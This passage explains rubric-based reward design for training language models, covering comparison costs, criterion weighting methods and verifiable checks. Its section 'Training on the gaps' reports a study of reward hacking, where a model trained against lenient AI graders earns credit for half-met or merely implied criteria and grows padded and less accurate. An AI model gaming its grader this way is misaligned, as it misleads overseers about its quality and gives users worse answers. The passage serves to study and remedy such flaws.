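A perfect fit can also mislead. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model always fits if the winning and losing answers in each pair come independently from two separate sources. This can happen when a developer takes "good" answers from a strong language model and "bad" ones from a weak one. The score of an answer is then

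r(y) = log(probability of y among winners / probability of y among losers).

If the strong model produces an answer four times as often as the weak one, that answer scores 1.39, whether it is better or just typical of the strong model's style.

Training needs fewer comparisons when the margins between answers are larger and when the comparisons connect the answers well. If people compare A only with B and C only with D, for example, their choices don't show how A ranks against C.

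### How many comparisons?

Reinforcement learning usually produces several answers to each request and rewards them relative to one another. The work of comparing every pair grows quickly, from 28 comparisons for 8 answers to 120 for 16. AI judges can also favour an answer because of its position, so in their benchmark tests Jia and colleagues evaluate each pair in both orders, which doubles the work, and count a preference only if the verdicts agree.

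During training, they instead pick one answer at random as an anchor and compare the others with it. This takes 7 comparisons for 8 answers and 15 for 16, so the number grows linearly. But the rewards then depend on which answer is picked. If the anchor is terrible, nearly every other answer may be "much better" on every criterion, and the scores will hardly separate good answers from mediocre ones.

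### Rules that buy each other off

Answer A won the weighted sum because its steps and its length made up for the missing warning. A developer could prevent this in this case by raising the warning's weight above 4, but in a rubric with 30 criteria, many small weights can still add up to more than a large one.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, address a related problem that grows during training. A model soon learns easy criteria, such as fluency, and the sum keeps rewarding them while harder requirements go unmet. Their method estimates how fully the highest-rewarded answers in the current group already satisfy each criterion, as a number P between 0 and 1. It then changes each weight in proportion to

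w × (1 − P)²,

leaving out a small constant, and rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.

Suppose P is 0.2 for warnings, 0.8 for steps and 0.9 for length. The weights of 3, 2 and 2 become about 6.65, 0.28 and 0.07. B's share of the total rises from 0.43 to 0.95, and B wins. But the method adjusts the weights by how often answers miss a criterion, regardless of how much the criterion matters. If nearly every answer contained a warning and most ran too long, it would shift weight from warnings to length.

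Across three models and six benchmarks, the better version of the method always beat the best alternative that Huang and colleagues tested, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. Two of the alternatives directly limit how much high marks can make up for low ones. One vetoes answers that break a hard rule, and the other gives most influence to an answer's lowest mark. Both did worse than ordinary weighted sums, by 3 to 5 points on average. But the benchmarks mostly measure general quality and don't show how often each model broke a hard rule, which is what a veto is meant to prevent.

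The Open Rubric System handles such rules by adding a separate term for requirements that a program can check:

reward = comparison score + γ × (1 if the answer passes, −1 if it fails).

The comparison score always lies between −2 and 2, so with one such check, any γ above 2 guarantees that an answer that passes gets a higher reward than one that fails. A program can easily count 80 words, but it can't reliably tell whether a warning covers the real danger. The developer still needs a judge for that, which makes the guarantee only as reliable as the judge's verdict.

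### Training on the gaps

A language model in training will find answers that score higher than they should. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and science rubrics from RubricHub. They trained the same small model with a weak AI grader and with a strong one, then had three leading models from different companies check the scores.

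With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising, but the three checkers' marks soon levelled off. In the medical answers, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria the grader had newly credited at the start of training, and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full marks when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, if the criterion was "warns against mixing cleaners and says to open a window", they might accept the warning alone. They also gave credit for things the answer only implied, or for mentioning the general topic.

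Even accurate grading did not solve the problem. The three checkers compared a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

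Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from what the rubrics reward. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing all the ways an answer can be wrong or padded. The researchers did not train with a rebalanced rubric, so they have not shown that this imbalance caused the decline.

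Every judge in this comparison was a language model. The checkers agreed with human experts reasonably well on individual criteria, but nobody asked patients or doctors which whole answers they preferred. People might be more forgiving of the extra length, since PRISM's participants gave longer answers higher scores, but they would be less likely to forgive the factual errors if they noticed them.

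One remedy is to repair faulty rubrics before training begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. The paper also describes an earlier method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to exploit one badly worded criterion, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. Reweighting the criteria has the same limit. If the rubric for the mould question has no criterion for false claims, changing its three weights won't stop the model from inventing a cleaning product.
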